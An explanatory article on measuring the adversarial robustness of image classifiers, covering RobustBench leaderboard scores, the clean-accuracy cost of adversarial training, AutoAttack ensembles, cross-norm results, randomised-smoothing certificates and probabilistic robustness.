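Some variants of adversarial training did badly when re-evaluated, including adversarial interpolation training under AutoAttack. A good result for the standard method therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for a new variant.

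### The best scores so far

The top CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Out of 100 test images, it classifies about 94 correctly, and AutoAttack can make it misclassify 20 of those. The model is a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images.

Mądry and colleagues' network, published in 2018, scores 44.04% on the same list. The best entry from 2019 scores 59.53%, the best from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the best from 2023 scores 71.07%. The newest entries date from 2024. Progress may have slowed since then, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

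On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget.

ImageNet tests use half that budget, 4/255. The leaderboard's record for robust accuracy at that budget was 59.56% in mid-2024. By then, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had described a much larger effort, training a giant vision transformer, ViT-g, on a web-scale dataset. It reports beating the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, which implies a robust accuracy of about 71%.

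### Is 100% the right target?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues built the top CIFAR-10 model while studying how robustness depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from such quantities, and used them to predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

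They also asked people to label images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some perturbations within the budget changed the image so much that its original label no longer fit.

If that estimate is right, the best model is about 16 points below people and 26 points below a perfect score. The estimate also undermines an assumption behind robust accuracy, that a change of up to 8/255 never alters what an image shows. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so this problem may be rarer on large photographs.

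### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. For example, suppose a classifier can use an animal's shape, which gives the right label for 90% of images, or a faint texture, which gives it for 98%. If a perturbation of 8/255 can reverse the texture but not the shape, ordinary training will favour the texture and reach 98% accuracy on unaltered images, with no robustness. Adversarial training will favour the shape and reach 90% accuracy on both unaltered and perturbed images.

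*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column covers only the ten most robust models for each test.

| Test | Average clean accuracy | Versus same or similar design | Versus best ordinary model | Top ten versus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49% | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
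| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | −3.5 | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61% | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12% | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that model may have a better design or more training data. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but about half the matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

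PRBench offers a more controlled comparison. Its ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.85% with ordinary training and 83.83% with PGD training, a drop of 11 points. The top CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench's list. But the top model is far larger and was trained on far more images, so the gap would probably be wider against an undefended model of its own design.

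A designer can also give up some robustness to recover clean accuracy. One system on the CIFAR-10 list mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy.

Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse model first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists a lower result for the model, 73.10%, which puts it in second place.

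### Checking AutoAttack with more attacks

Most of these scores come from AutoAttack. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested how much a larger set of attacks would lower them, using 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences, with 1,000 images for each. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that searches for the smallest perturbation.

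Running every attack in full would take too long, so they built a smaller ensemble for each norm. Their program repeatedly gave more model passes to whichever attack improved the robustness curves most per extra pass. They used 17 of the models to choose the allocation and tested it on the other 13. The largest ensembles used up to 12,000 passes per image.

The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack at the usual budgets. The average difference covers the 13 test models, and the other results cover all 30.

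| Norm | Budget (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | Ensemble at least as strong | Average change in robust accuracy | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12, 40 | 20 of 30 | −0.6 points | 34.5% to 32.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5, 3 | 29 of 30 | −1.5 points | 20.3% to 15.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255, 4/255 | 13 of 30 | +0.2 points | 27.7% to 27.2% |

In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and used at most 6,691 passes per image. But the ensemble had a harder task, because it had to estimate the whole curve instead of one point.

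Scionis and colleagues also compared whole curves, using AttackBench's optimality score. The score is a share of area, so its percentages are not points of robust accuracy. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack scored at least 98.3% on every model, less than two points below the full pool of attacks. Its lowest scores in ℓ1 and ℓ2 were about 94%.

The ℓ∞ scores of adversarially trained models therefore look fairly reliable, at least against known gradient attacks. The pool contained no black-box attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't properly test defences that obscure their gradients.

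### When the ranking depends on the budget

A leaderboard uses one budget, but two models' robustness curves can cross. The following made-up models show what can happen.

| ℓ∞ budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 85% | 70% | 48% | 25% |
| Model B | 86% | 77% | 66% | 54% | 41% |

Model A is four points ahead at the standard budget, but model B is six points ahead at 12/255. A is the better choice for someone who expects only tiny perturbations, and B is better for larger ones.

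Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places across those budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two places. Some of these moves could come from tiny differences, since many models have nearly equal scores and every model's accuracy is close to zero at very large budgets.

Some of the crossings involve large differences, however. In ℓ2, at the standard budget of 0.5, a network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations scored 70.3%, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together scored 58.9%. The second network still has slightly more area under its whole curve because it is more accurate under larger perturbations.

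Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by this area. For each image, they find the model that takes the largest perturbation to fool, and use those perturbation sizes to draw the curve of an imaginary best defence. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best one.

The area under the curve avoids choosing a single ε, but it discards information. Up to 16/255, the average height of the curve is 65.6% for model A and 65.1% for model B, so their areas are almost equal even though the models suit different purposes. The area also gives weight to large perturbations, some of which may change what a person sees. Scionis and colleagues themselves recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

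### Training in one norm and attacking in another

The norm can matter more than the budget. The table shows CIFAR-10 models from the same study, attacked at the standard budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. Each figure is the lower of the AutoAttack and largest-ensemble results.

| Trained against | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (WideResNet) | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
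| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 models come from the same paper, so they give the clearest comparison. Training against ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowers robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by 13 points and raises it against ℓ1 attacks by 39.

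The budgets help explain this pattern. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 2.3/255. Training against changes of 8/255 already includes larger perturbations of that kind. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, and ℓ∞ training includes no such changes.

Training against three norms together did not produce the best result for any of them, and the model trained only against ℓ1 did as well or better on all three. But these models also differ in design and training method, so the table doesn't show that training against several norms is a bad idea.

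Two ImageNet models with similar robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations can differ widely in their robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. Of two models trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, one had 51.3% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and the other had 45.2%. The first model's robust accuracy was 31.3% in ℓ2 and 40.7% in ℓ1, while the second's was 4.8% and 8.1%.

### Certified robustness

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. They argue that if a quick attack puts the new model's curve below the old model's, the new model can be rejected, because further attacks can only lower its curve. This is sensible in practice, but it doesn't prove that the old model is more robust, because the old model's curve is also an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

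Proving that one model is more robust than another requires a lower bound on the first model's robustness that is higher than an upper bound on the second's. Certified robustness provides the lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the model's label for a particular image.

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for large networks because it treats the network as a black box. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common label:

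g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the most common class has probability p_A and the next has probability p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change the label:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

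The two-class formula is easiest to understand for a flat boundary at distance d from the image. The noise moves the image across it only when the noise's component toward the boundary exceeds d, so the original label has probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), which gives d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so a curved one with the same p_A can't make the smoothed classifier easier to fool.

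For example, if σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Doubling the noise to 0.5 would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but the network would have to classify much noisier images. If p_A fell to 0.74, the radius would be 0.32 again.

The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the program estimates it from random samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

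Such certificates are hard to compare with the usual ℓ∞ scores. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well beyond that maximum. The radius of 0.32 guarantees safety only for ℓ∞ changes of up to about 1.5/255.

The certified model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which uses a different method, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The best accuracy measured under attack is 73.71%, more than 41 points higher. The list mainly collects defences without proofs, so stronger certified models may exist elsewhere.

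Despite this 41-point gap, the top model's true robust accuracy could be close to its score of 73.71%. No one has a useful lower bound for that model.

The certified model is also provably more robust than seven others on the list, on the test images at this budget, because attacks have reduced those seven to below 32.24%. The order of any two models without certificates could still change if someone found a better attack.

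### Small perturbations and real attackers

A limit on the norm of a perturbation is at best a rough approximation of what a real attacker can do. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but where black meets white, some pixel values change by 1 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An attacker may also crop the image, add a sticker or use a different photograph. A high score at 8/255 doesn't guarantee robustness to any of these changes.

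Robust accuracy is also calculated as if the attacker had to use a given image. The top CIFAR-10 model is vulnerable on about 21% of the images it classifies correctly. If an attacker can choose among ten such images picked at random, there is a 91% chance that at least one can be altered to fool the model. A filter with a robust accuracy of 74% may therefore offer little protection against someone who needs to get only one banned image past it.

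The case for testing with small-norm changes is that the test is precise and repeatable. An attacker could also make some of these changes to an uploaded file, so a model that fails the test has a real weakness. Croce and colleagues add that ℓp-robust models have proved useful for other purposes, such as transferring a network to a new task and interpreting what it has learned.

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial robustness extends to natural changes in images. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

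### Robustness to random perturbations

Where there is no attacker, the worst possible perturbation may be less important than a typical one. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model still gives the right label after a random perturbation:

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y), where δ is random and no larger than γ

In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues measured this for 229 models. The table shows three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PRBench averages probabilistic robustness only over images that the model classified correctly without noise. The last two columns multiply those averages by clean accuracy to estimate the share of all images the model would classify correctly with noise.

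| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03, correct images | Noise up to 0.12, correct images | Noise up to 0.03, all images | Noise up to 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

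The ordinary network withstands 97.64% of random perturbations of about 8/255, but AutoAttack can fool it on every image. Both results are correct because adversarial examples can exist for every image and still be very rare among the possible perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", which holds for the images a model already classifies correctly. Over all images, the PGD-trained network does much better than the ordinary one with strong noise but about nine points worse with weak noise, because it makes more mistakes even without noise.

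Another method in the study trains on the worst of several random perturbations. Its network had 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its worst-case robustness.

Probabilistic robustness is much easier to measure reliably, because random samples give an unbiased estimate with a known margin of error, which an attack can't provide. But the score depends on the type of noise. At a strength of 0.12, the ordinary network scores 47.07% for uniform noise and 30.6% for Gaussian noise. So the measure is most useful when engineers know what kind of noise to expect, for example from a particular camera.
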